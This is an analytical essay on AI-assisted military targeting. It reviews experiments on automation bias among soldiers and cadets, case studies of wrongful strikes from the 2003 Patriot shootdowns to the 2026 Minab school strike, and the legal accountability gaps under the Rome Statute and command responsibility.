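The largest experiments on military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system that recommends targets, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with two colleagues, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

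This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But it compares trust in two sources, and the participants may have trusted both too much. It also measures how willing people were to approve strikes, not whether they approved the right ones. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that makes the colonel approve more AI recommendations makes the farmers safer only if it also helps her spot the irrigation pipes.

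In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether officer cadets made the right choice about when to shoot. The cadets had to protect a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled gun. They watched clips of a person approaching and had to shoot if the person pulled out a weapon, but not a camera or a phone. The researchers added labels to some clips, as if software had identified the object on the screen. Some clips had a correct label, some had a wrong one and some had none.

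The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers thought the clips might have been too clear for labels to matter, so they showed darkened, blurred versions to another 27 cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still made no significant difference. The second test had only about 100 decisions for each type of label, so it could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

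These cadets could see the person for themselves, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which was reasonable because half the labels were wrong. But their own judgment was not always reliable. For the clear clips, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 94% when a man in uniform produced a rifle and 32% when he produced an oddly shaped camera. A reliable label might have helped them avoid mistakes about the camera.

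Machines can also influence how people value lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

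There was no factually correct answer, so the result is not evidence of automation bias. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. Still, the result suggests that software could influence how much risk to civilians the colonel accepts, as well as what she believes about the lorry.

### What reduces the error

Explanations seem to help most when they give people something to check. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs encourage users to check a machine's output for themselves, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports a similar result from 98 students who identified ships through a simulated periscope with an automated aid. The aid was always right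 in clear weather and always wrong in fog. The information it gave about the task could help students judge when to trust it, but a superficially human manner did not.

None of the experiments on force described here tested a numerical score like the lorry's 0.87, but the aircraft studies tested something similar, a description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The matched civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but the description was no guide to accuracy, because the advice was right half the time in both cases. A misleading score could therefore distort the decisions of an officer who pays attention to such information more than those of an officer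 who ignores it.

Information about a machine's typical errors may be more useful. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an aid whose false alarm rate changed partway through. People who knew the rate stayed about equally ready to call something a mine, while those who didn't know it seemed to become more or less ready as the rate changed. People were also worse at telling mines from other objects with an aid that gave many false alarms than with no aid.

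The evidence on time pressure is less clear. People in the larger aircraft study changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds could also hide more of the aircraft, so people may have been responding reasonably to having less evidence. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people looking for undersea threats, found that tired participants were more confident in their false alarms. Participants did no better with the automatic aid when they were alert, but their detection with it did not get worse when they were tired.

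Training is the most hopeful explanation for the West Point results, but the study can't confirm it because the cadets also differed from the civilians in nationality and knowledge of AI, and took the test three years later. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group of cadets, then give the trained and untrained cadets the same wrong advice.

The aircraft and drone experiments both asked people for their own judgement before showing them the advice. People in the drone experiments still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They might have done even worse without this safeguard, but no comparison group saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation beforehand or showing advice only on request. The evidence they cite that such measures reduce overtrust comes from a task about planning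 healthy meals.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. If the colonel can approve a strike with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, the design encourages approval.

Paying people to be accurate may not make up for bad AI advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a civilian experiment in which people answered questions with advice from an AI that was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised the share they got right from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right.

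### From volunteers to a headquarters

Experiments on volunteers can show that an effect is possible and which designs make it larger or smaller, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained officer would approve a wrong target in war. An officer may know the area and the software well, and knows that people will die if she is wrong. She may also be exhausted, under fire or under orders to clear a list by noon. Some of these differences would make errors rarer than in the laboratory and others more common, so no simple correction converts a laboratory error rate into a wartime one.

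Even samples from the armed forces only partly represent the people who approve strikes. The Australian cadets complained of repeated actors and a lack of urgency, and hardly any had been in combat. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who were more experienced, but he measured their trust in AI, not whether they would reject its mistakes. The Israeli personnel were the closest match, but they knew they were in a study, and their caution is hard to reconcile with the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza.

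The machines in these experiments are also less accurate than the ones an army would choose to use. In the aircraft, drone and Australian studies, the advice was wrong half the time. If the colonel's software is wrong only one time in ten, she may approve dozens of good recommendations before she sees a bad one. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Experiments with unreliable machines may therefore understate how often people miss the rare mistakes of a reliable one.

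Counting changed answers also misses errors that happen before anyone sees a recommendation. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which a system filters out competing explanations and shows the commander one best target. The farmyard software might have rated "farm vehicle carrying pipes" almost as likely as "rocket carrier" but shown the colonel only "rocket carrier". The colonel might then never think of irrigation pipes, whereas participants in the aircraft study always knew the plane could be friendly or hostile.

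## Strikes in which the people deciding lacked information

In a war, the fact that would stop an attack may be held at another headquarters, cut off by a broken radio link or recorded in a file that nobody opens. Investigators and reporters have reconstructed, in varying detail, four cases in which the people who approved or fired lacked such a fact.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base. Both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

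The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar, and their rules let them fire in self-defense, so the classification also made the jet one of the few things they could attack without asking anyone.

The Tornado's base knew it was returning, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a neighbouring battery. A British board of inquiry concluded that a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped them. They could have held fire, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and nothing on their screens contradicted it. The board also criticised the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which covered models from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. Those criteria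 are fair evidence for the view that officials make the decision to use lethal force when they approve a system.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied both incidents, an officer told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. By his account, nobody made a separate decision to fire, and the last person who could have refused thought the battery was only preparing.

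The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles. If a system misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The crews had trained for a war with many more missiles and far fewer friendly aircraft, in which trusting the computer would have made more sense.

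### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, six years after a German colonel ordered the tanker strike near the Afghan city of Kunduz, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in the city for about half an hour. No AI had recommended the target. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. Afghan troops had asked for an attack on a different building several hundred metres away, an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized.

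The commander of a US special forces team on the ground had formal authority over the strike, but he could see neither building and relied on a description from the Afghans. The gunship's crew could see the hospital but did not know it was a hospital. They had taken off early, without the list of protected sites, and an equipment failure had cut off their video and electronic messages. They had also moved to a wider orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. From there, their sensors matched the target's coordinates to an empty field, so they picked the nearest large building that fitted the description.

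When the gunship moved closer again, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but US Central Command's investigators found that the crew still relied on the description. The crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital and had asked the ground team about the target. The team couldn't resolve the crew's doubts because it knew less about the building than the crew did.

The US headquarters at Bagram had the missing information, the hospital's coordinates, which MSF had sent to the military again only four days before. A minute before firing, the gunship crew radioed their target's coordinates to Bagram, where nobody noticed that they matched the hospital's. MSF telephoned about twelve minutes after the first shots. The headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

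The crew had the right to hold fire and some reason to do so. Staff at Bagram had a conclusive reason to stop the attack and at least a minute in which to do it. Since neither stopped it, the case counts against the idea that requiring a second person's consent is enough protection. It also suggests a use for software, because a very simple program could have compared the coordinates with the no-strike list in under a second, although someone at Bagram would still have had to type in what the crew had said over the radio.

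### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings for attack in Gaza. Another system, Lavender, rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group, according to a 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct, and the army then allowed wide use of the list.

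If one name in ten was wrong throughout, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong to an armed group. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed by mistake. The length of the list depended on the threshold, so the error rate probably changed with it. A check of this kind also cannot be more reliable than the intelligence the checkers used. The officers said the wrong names included police and civil defence workers, men who shared a name with a fighter, and people who had been given a fighter's old phone.

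The officer approving an attack had the authority to reject a name and worked within limits that senior commanders had set on how many civilians an attack could kill. The underlying recordings and messages sometimes contained facts that might have shown a mistake, but the officers said they did not have to examine this material. In other cases, perhaps only the man's family and neighbours knew these facts. Information was also missing just before some attacks. Another program alerted officers when a listed man entered his home, but according to the report, aircraft sometimes bombed the house hours later, after he had left and while his family was inside.

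Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, a rate at which one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred officers working eight-hour days could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in just over 15 days. The army would have needed to find those officers and accept the delay, but a longer review appears to have been possible. It would have helped only if the officers had examined the underlying intelligence.

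The army denies that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It describes the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says its analysts must examine each target independently. This explains who has the right to decide, but the officers were describing how people used that right in practice. An army can require an independent examination even when nobody at headquarters has time for one. Records of how long each approval took and what information the approver had opened would do much to settle the dispute, but the army has not published them.

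The Gospel raises a similar question about buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The army has said it wants a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is reassuring if the person identified the target independently, but aiming for agreement may teach officers not to object when they start from the recommendation.

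### The school at Minab, 2026

US and Israeli forces began striking Iran at 9:45 on the morning of 28 February 2026. A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab an hour later, according to a provincial governor cited by Amnesty International. Parents were hurrying there to take their children home. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by March a preliminary US assessment had found American forces at fault.

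Nobody has established a final death toll for the school strike. The lowest recent figure is 156, including 120 children, in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* supports the same total. It reports that experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted at least 178 dead in two strikes in a September report, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 at the school. Iranian state media gave 168 for the school, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave 175 or more, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* says more than 100 schoolchildren were killed and describes how the group recorded victims by name and age.

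The UN's experts also concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the naval compound next door. If they are right, the planners misidentified the building. One person familiar with the strike said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target, while another knew only of an arms depot in the area, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

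The Pentagon has not said publicly who approved the target. Central Command ran the campaign, and the target probably came from a list that the command maintains, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The United States built that list over decades, and military lawyers reviewed it.

Many people outside Central Command knew the building was a school. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website, and it appeared in Iranian business listings. Satellite pictures showed the wall that separated it from the compound. According to The Decoder, a US government analyst noted in 2019 that the building was a school, but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database, and nobody planning the strike saw the note. The official databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Bloomberg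 reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

The entry may have gone uncorrected because few people were looking at it. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. Dividing scarce analysts this way may be reasonable in peacetime, but it becomes dangerous when a war begins and a commander draws on the whole list at once.

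The best chance to refuse came one or two days before the strike, when reviewers would normally have rechecked each target. Albergotti's sources said that if the reviewers had noticed something odd, they would have asked for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of satellite images. But reviewers who saw only a recent picture labelled as a military site had little reason to request that comparison, which they needed in order to see that the site had changed. The crew that launched the missile had even less information than the reviewers.

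O'Connor also writes that news organisations have reported ignored warnings as a cause, along with outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. If the only warning was the 2019 note, the fault was mainly in the databases, because the people approving the strike could not have ignored a note they never received. But if someone told them that the building might be a school and they went ahead, they knew the relevant fact and could have refused. The public evidence does not show which happened.

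### Whether people or AI were at fault at Minab

In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake probably reflected a common kind of human error in wartime. Investigators had examined whether AI or other data software had caused it and thought that unlikely. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound at Minab was a fixed site that analysts had listed long before the war.

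AI has a larger part in other accounts of the campaign. Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude, then running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the New York Times report, however, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers.

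These accounts can be reconciled. AI almost certainly did not cause the original mistake, because the site was on file as military years before anyone used Maven in this way. It could still have contributed to the strike if the software moved an old entry to the top of a list, or if planners assumed that a modern system had already checked it. "Over-reliance on AI" might mean either of these. The claim that people were at fault is consistent with both, since people decide how far to rely on the software.

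Cuts to the staff who might have questioned the entry are another possible cause. Zhang reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026) that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. The team was part of a wider programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. Nobody has shown that the missing staff would have caught this mistake, though finding a school beside a naval base is close to what the programme was for.

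The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, according to an Associated Press reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in July. A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's review, and lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held back, according to KEYT. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

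Lotz reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) that the UN's experts concluded the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The experts asked to meet US officials but received no reply, and the White House dismissed their report. Their conclusion on verification is still persuasive. It doesn't depend on whether AI was involved, because checking public sources was feasible either way.

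### A thousand targets in a day

People who suspect that nobody could have checked the targets properly most often cite the speed of the campaign. A single approver reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but ten approvers working in parallel would have a little over 14 minutes. If the same ten had spread the work over the 48 hours before the first strike, they would have had almost 29 minutes per target.

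The times of 86 seconds and 14 minutes are only arithmetic, and no source reports that anyone spent either on the school. O'Connor's figure of more than 1,000 targets combines US and Israeli strikes, so two forces may have shared the work. But several people normally have to look at each target, so ten approvers need many more analysts and lawyers to support them.

Even so, the arithmetic helps show whether the reviewers of the Minab strike lacked the time to look beyond the database or a reason to. Finding the school's website might take a few minutes, which is too long for the lone approver but easy for one of the ten. If the reviewers had about 14 minutes, they had time to search, but they would have needed an instruction to look outside the database or a reason to doubt it.

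Speed may have mattered more later in the war. The two forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, about one every three minutes. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. A force in that position has to slow down or find new targets, which it has had less time to study.

### What AI added

The table describes the Tornado for the Patriot case.

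| Strike | Formal authority | Who had the missing fact | Chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Battery crew, in self-defence | The Tornado's base | The crew had about a minute but saw no sign of a mistake |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Ground commander | Headquarters at Bagram, and MSF | The aircrew had doubts, and Bagram had a minute before the first shot |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Intelligence officers, within commanders' limits | Sometimes the army's own files, sometimes only people in Gaza | An officer could reject a name but reportedly spent 20 seconds on it |
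| Minab, 2026 | Not public | An analyst in 2019, and anyone who looked online | Reviewers had a day or two but probably saw only the outdated entry |

In all four cases, someone could have refused to strike, and often the force or its allies already had the information that would have justified refusing. None of these communication failures required AI. The hospital strike involved none, and the Patriots in 2003 followed fixed rules that people had written. AI's contribution is clearest in Gaza. If the officers are right, software there produced more names than intelligence staff could have produced by hand, and the army approved them fast enough to keep up. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who said such harm had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warns that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make this kind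 of error faster.

AI might also have prevented the strike on the school. Albergotti argues that software could have compared the old and new satellite images or found the school online, and some targeting experts want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so the old label will still be there if an analyst dismisses the warning or planners use a different tool.

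Pentagon data from 2024 give some reason for caution about such checks. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The system has changed since then. Recognising a lorry in a picture is also a different task from discovering that a known building has become a school, so the figures are more relevant to the white lorry in the farmyard than to Minab.

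These cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often AI recommendations lead to mistaken strikes, because they drew attention for going wrong or for reportedly involving little checking. When a reviewer finds a school's website and removes the building from the target list, there is no strike to investigate. To compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, a force would have to count the targets its staff rejected, record why they rejected them, and check afterwards what it had hit. Lewis thinks checking what was hit matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

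## Who answers for a wrongful strike

No court appears to have convicted anyone over the Patriot shootings, the 2015 hospital strike in Kunduz or the school strike at Minab, although in each case someone had the authority to prevent the attack. Criminal courts mostly ask what each person knew and intended, rather than who had the authority to approve the strike. If the same false report misled everyone, a court may find nobody guilty.

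A strike on the wrong people is not always unlawful, since an attacker who took every feasible precaution may still make a mistake. Even an unlawful strike is not always a crime, because most war crimes also require a guilty state of mind.

### The shooter's own crime

The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute normally requires "intent and knowledge" for a crime. The pilot over the farmyard would be guilty of attacking civilians only if he fired at the two men knowing they were civilians. If he honestly took them for a rocket team, his mistake is a defence. The statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so a careless pilot has the same defence as a careful one, though judges may find him harder to believe if the irrigation pump was in plain view.

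If the error was in the software or its data, the pilot has an almost complete defence, because he knew only that the colonel had cleared an attack on a white lorry, and the clearance did not look illegal.

National law can punish carelessness that the Rome Statute does not cover, and a military can discipline its members without a trial. US Central Command announced discipline for 16 people over the hospital strike, but did not regard it as a war crime because nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

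### The approver's crime

The colonel's guilt depends on the same state of mind. She would have to have known that the men were farmers or, if the charge is causing excessive civilian harm, that the harm would be clearly excessive. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* explains that neither a failure to take precautions nor a mistaken strike is in itself a war crime under current international law. But it suggests that deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply a form of indirect intent.

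Suppose the colonel knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong. Any one strike she approves will probably hit the right target, but if she approves 100, the chance that all of them do is about one in 38,000. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if she is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a prosecutor could argue that the colonel met this standard when she approved the whole list.

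Her lawyer would answer that she believed each target was probably a fighter, and that any long list contains errors, even one made by hand. That defence would probably succeed today. It would be weaker if the error rate were 40%, or if she had turned down an easy check that would have caught most of the mistakes.

A court would also have to consider why the colonel trusted the software. Coco, who writes about the criminal responsibility of people operating such systems, distinguishes automation bias from complacency. In his terms, she shows automation bias if she follows the score despite footage of a different tailgate, and complacency if she trusts the software so much that she stops looking for mistakes. Her claim of an honest belief needs more explaining in the first case, because she had the contrary evidence in front of her.

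### The superior's liability for subordinates

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control if the crimes resulted from his failure to control those forces properly, he knew or should have known about the crimes, and he did not take all reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is much easier than proving intent, so this looks like a promising way to hold the general who accepted the software liable.

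Prosecuting the general for command responsibility usually fails because a subordinate must have committed a crime. If analysts knowingly put civilians on the list to meet a quota, the general who should have noticed can be guilty. If they honestly passed on the software's mistakes, neither they nor the colonel committed a war crime, so the general isn't responsible for one. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the test is whether he should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes, not whether he should have known that the lorry was carrying pipes. He could have bought the software without asking how often it was wrong and still not be liable under the article.

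Civilian superiors are even harder to reach. They must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

Lawyers call the result an accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of human soldiers to play down the gap these weapons create. Heller has a point, since Colonel Klein escaped prosecution for the Kunduz tanker strike, which involved no AI. But the gap is worth closing even if it existed before AI, and software that produces more targets can lead to more deaths for which nobody answers.

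### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody proves that an official meant harm. The Rome Statute does not change this responsibility, whether or not a court convicts anyone. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that a state stays responsible for an autonomous weapon because a commander must authorise its use. If armed forces ever used a weapon that could rewrite its own rules, the article would treat that weapon as an agent of the state.

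Holding the state responsible works best when the relevant facts were hidden inside a system or its data. At Minab, the people who approved the strike apparently never saw the 2019 note about the school. That helps each of them defend their own conduct, but it is a poor excuse for the United States, which employed both the note's author and the planners. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly objects to asking only whether an AI misidentified the school, because the software was part of a larger targeting system.

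This route is hard to enforce because few courts can hear a claim against a state over an airstrike. Whether a state broke the law of war depends largely on whether its commanders acted reasonably, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation.

### The reasonable commander and General Rendulic

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the reasonable commander test as asking what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions, in good faith and on the information known at the time. In a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based the test on "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator". The rest of the tribunal's test, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), asks whether such a person, making reasonable use of the available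 information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

The rule against judging by hindsight is often traced to the case of General Lothar Rendulic. In late 1944 he was leading a German army out of Finland and into northern Norway, with Soviet troops behind him. Germany had recalled his four best mountain divisions, about half his strength. He knew the Soviets could follow by land or put troops ashore behind his lines, but cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. His army removed most of the people of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, and destroyed their houses, bridges and ports. The Soviets did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

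A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic with other generals in what became known as the Hostage Case. According to the judgment in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges had to consider the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and they did not decide whether the destruction had been necessary. They found that Rendulic could honestly have believed it was urgently necessary and acquitted him on this charge, though they convicted him on others.

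Bones and Hatlehol (2024), in *The Inclusion of Finnmark’s Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, point out that another tribunal had already convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts. They argue that Rendulic's judges did not consider all the available information. Applying the same tolerance to killing people would also extend it considerably, because the charge was about destroying property. Even so, the Swedish Defence University's *Honest Errors?* (2021) calls the resulting "Rendulic Rule" a key principle of modern customary law.

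### Whether the rule rewards ignorance

Taken alone, the Rendulic ruling could encourage a colonel to avoid finding out about the software's errors. If she never learns that it confuses pipes with launch tubes, she will honestly believe that the lorry is a rocket carrier.

The same judgment greatly limits that excuse. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the Balkans, had received reports of mass reprisal killings. The judges held that a commanding general whose reports are incomplete must ask for more information, and cannot use his failure to ask as a defence. They wrote that List's successor, Walter Kuntze, "cannot close his eyes to what is going on around him". List and Kuntze had reports at their own headquarters, whereas the information Rendulic lacked was very hard to get.

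Those rulings were about generals governing occupied territory and crimes committed by people there, so they apply to software only by analogy, but the analogy is a good one. If a test report at the colonel's headquarters gives the software's error rate, she should not be able to plead that she never opened it. If the report is missing, she should ask for it. If nobody will give it to her, she lacks the information, as Rendulic did, but she may still be able to do without the software.

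Other lawyers reach similar conclusions from the duty to verify targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that a force using AI in targeting must also take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. Trabucco and Larsen say that a commander must stop using a system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if her superiors have told her to use it. They recommend giving Danish commanders information about how developers trained and tested such systems and what risks remain.

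The colonel needs to know how often the software is wrong about lorries on farmland, not just its overall error rate, and whether the software has changed since it was tested. Someone must first have measured these things. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, but Trabucco and Larsen report that there is no global consensus on whether this covers software that only recommends targets. They think testing during procurement could partly fill this gap.

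Software may also change what counts as reasonable. Trabucco and Larsen expect people to demand more certainty from commanders who have better tools. Dorsey worries about anchoring, in which a commander who has seen the software's casualty estimate shifts her own judgement towards it. If every trained commander does this, comparing the colonel with her peers will not reveal the bias.

The law requires a commander to seek information, but failing to do so is rarely a war crime. If a colonel should have asked for the AI's error rate but didn't, the attack she ordered may be unlawful, yet she could still argue at a criminal trial that she made an honest mistake.

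### Software as a "digital subordinate"

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to close this gap by adapting existing law. They would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to ensure its proper "training", including testing and correction, and intervene when it goes wrong. Only people would be punished, since disciplining a program is pointless. They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of different parts of the system, and hold them liable for what they should have known.

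This puts the duty on people who can find out how the software fails, but it fits Article 28 badly. A program has no intent, so it cannot commit the crime its "commander" is supposed to answer for. A procurement officer may have no control over the software once a brigade is using it. Civilian developers would normally face the stricter test for civilian superiors, which requires more than carelessness.

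Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal relies on the law of accessories, people who help with someone else's crime. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons knowing what the attackers were likely to do. Under the proposal, courts would similarly convict people who knowingly contribute to the use of software that is likely to cause unlawful attacks, treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator".

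But the fighters whom Katanga helped meant to commit crimes, while the colonel's brigade means to hit a rocket team. The Rome Statute requires this kind of accessory either to aim to further a group's criminal purpose or to know that the group intends a crime. Scharf and Bazzy also hope to remove the incentive to remain ignorant, which a rule that punishes only knowing contributions would leave in place. In one passage they extend the rule to people who "should have known". That would help reduce the incentive, but it goes beyond the statute.

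### Strict liability

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, a more radical proposal under which a court could convict someone without proving intent, knowledge or even carelessness. They discuss versions by Swart (2023) and by Williams and Westlake (2025). By Scharf and Bazzy's account, Williams and Westlake would make participation in an AI-assisted military system enough for criminal responsibility, whatever the person intended.

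Under strict liability, nobody could escape responsibility by not asking questions, and prosecutors would not have to reconstruct why the software gave the lorry a score of 0.87. Scharf and Bazzy reply that serious international crimes have traditionally required moral fault. Strict liability would also need a new treaty and changes to the Rome Statute, and they cite a fear that governments might weaken the Geneva Conventions if they were reopened.

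Strict liability would also punish careful people. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, the colonel with the strong check still struck 2 wrong targets. She could be guilty of two war crimes despite doing her job well. She might respond by refusing sound attacks or leaving the approval to someone else.

Strict liability makes more sense for compensation. A state could pay victims' families after every mistaken strike, without anyone having to prove fault. If payments matched the $5,000 that Germany paid for each death in Kunduz, however, a force would have little financial reason to buy better software.

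In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps fault as the basis of guilt but shifts the burden of proof to superiors. A general would have to produce evidence in his defence, perhaps that he had asked about the error rate and acted on the answer. This is fairer than strict liability and would give superiors a strong reason to keep records. But an innocent general could be convicted because a contractor or an ally kept the relevant files secret.

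### Blame on the nearest person

Outside the courtroom, people may blame someone who could have done little to prevent the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. She argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

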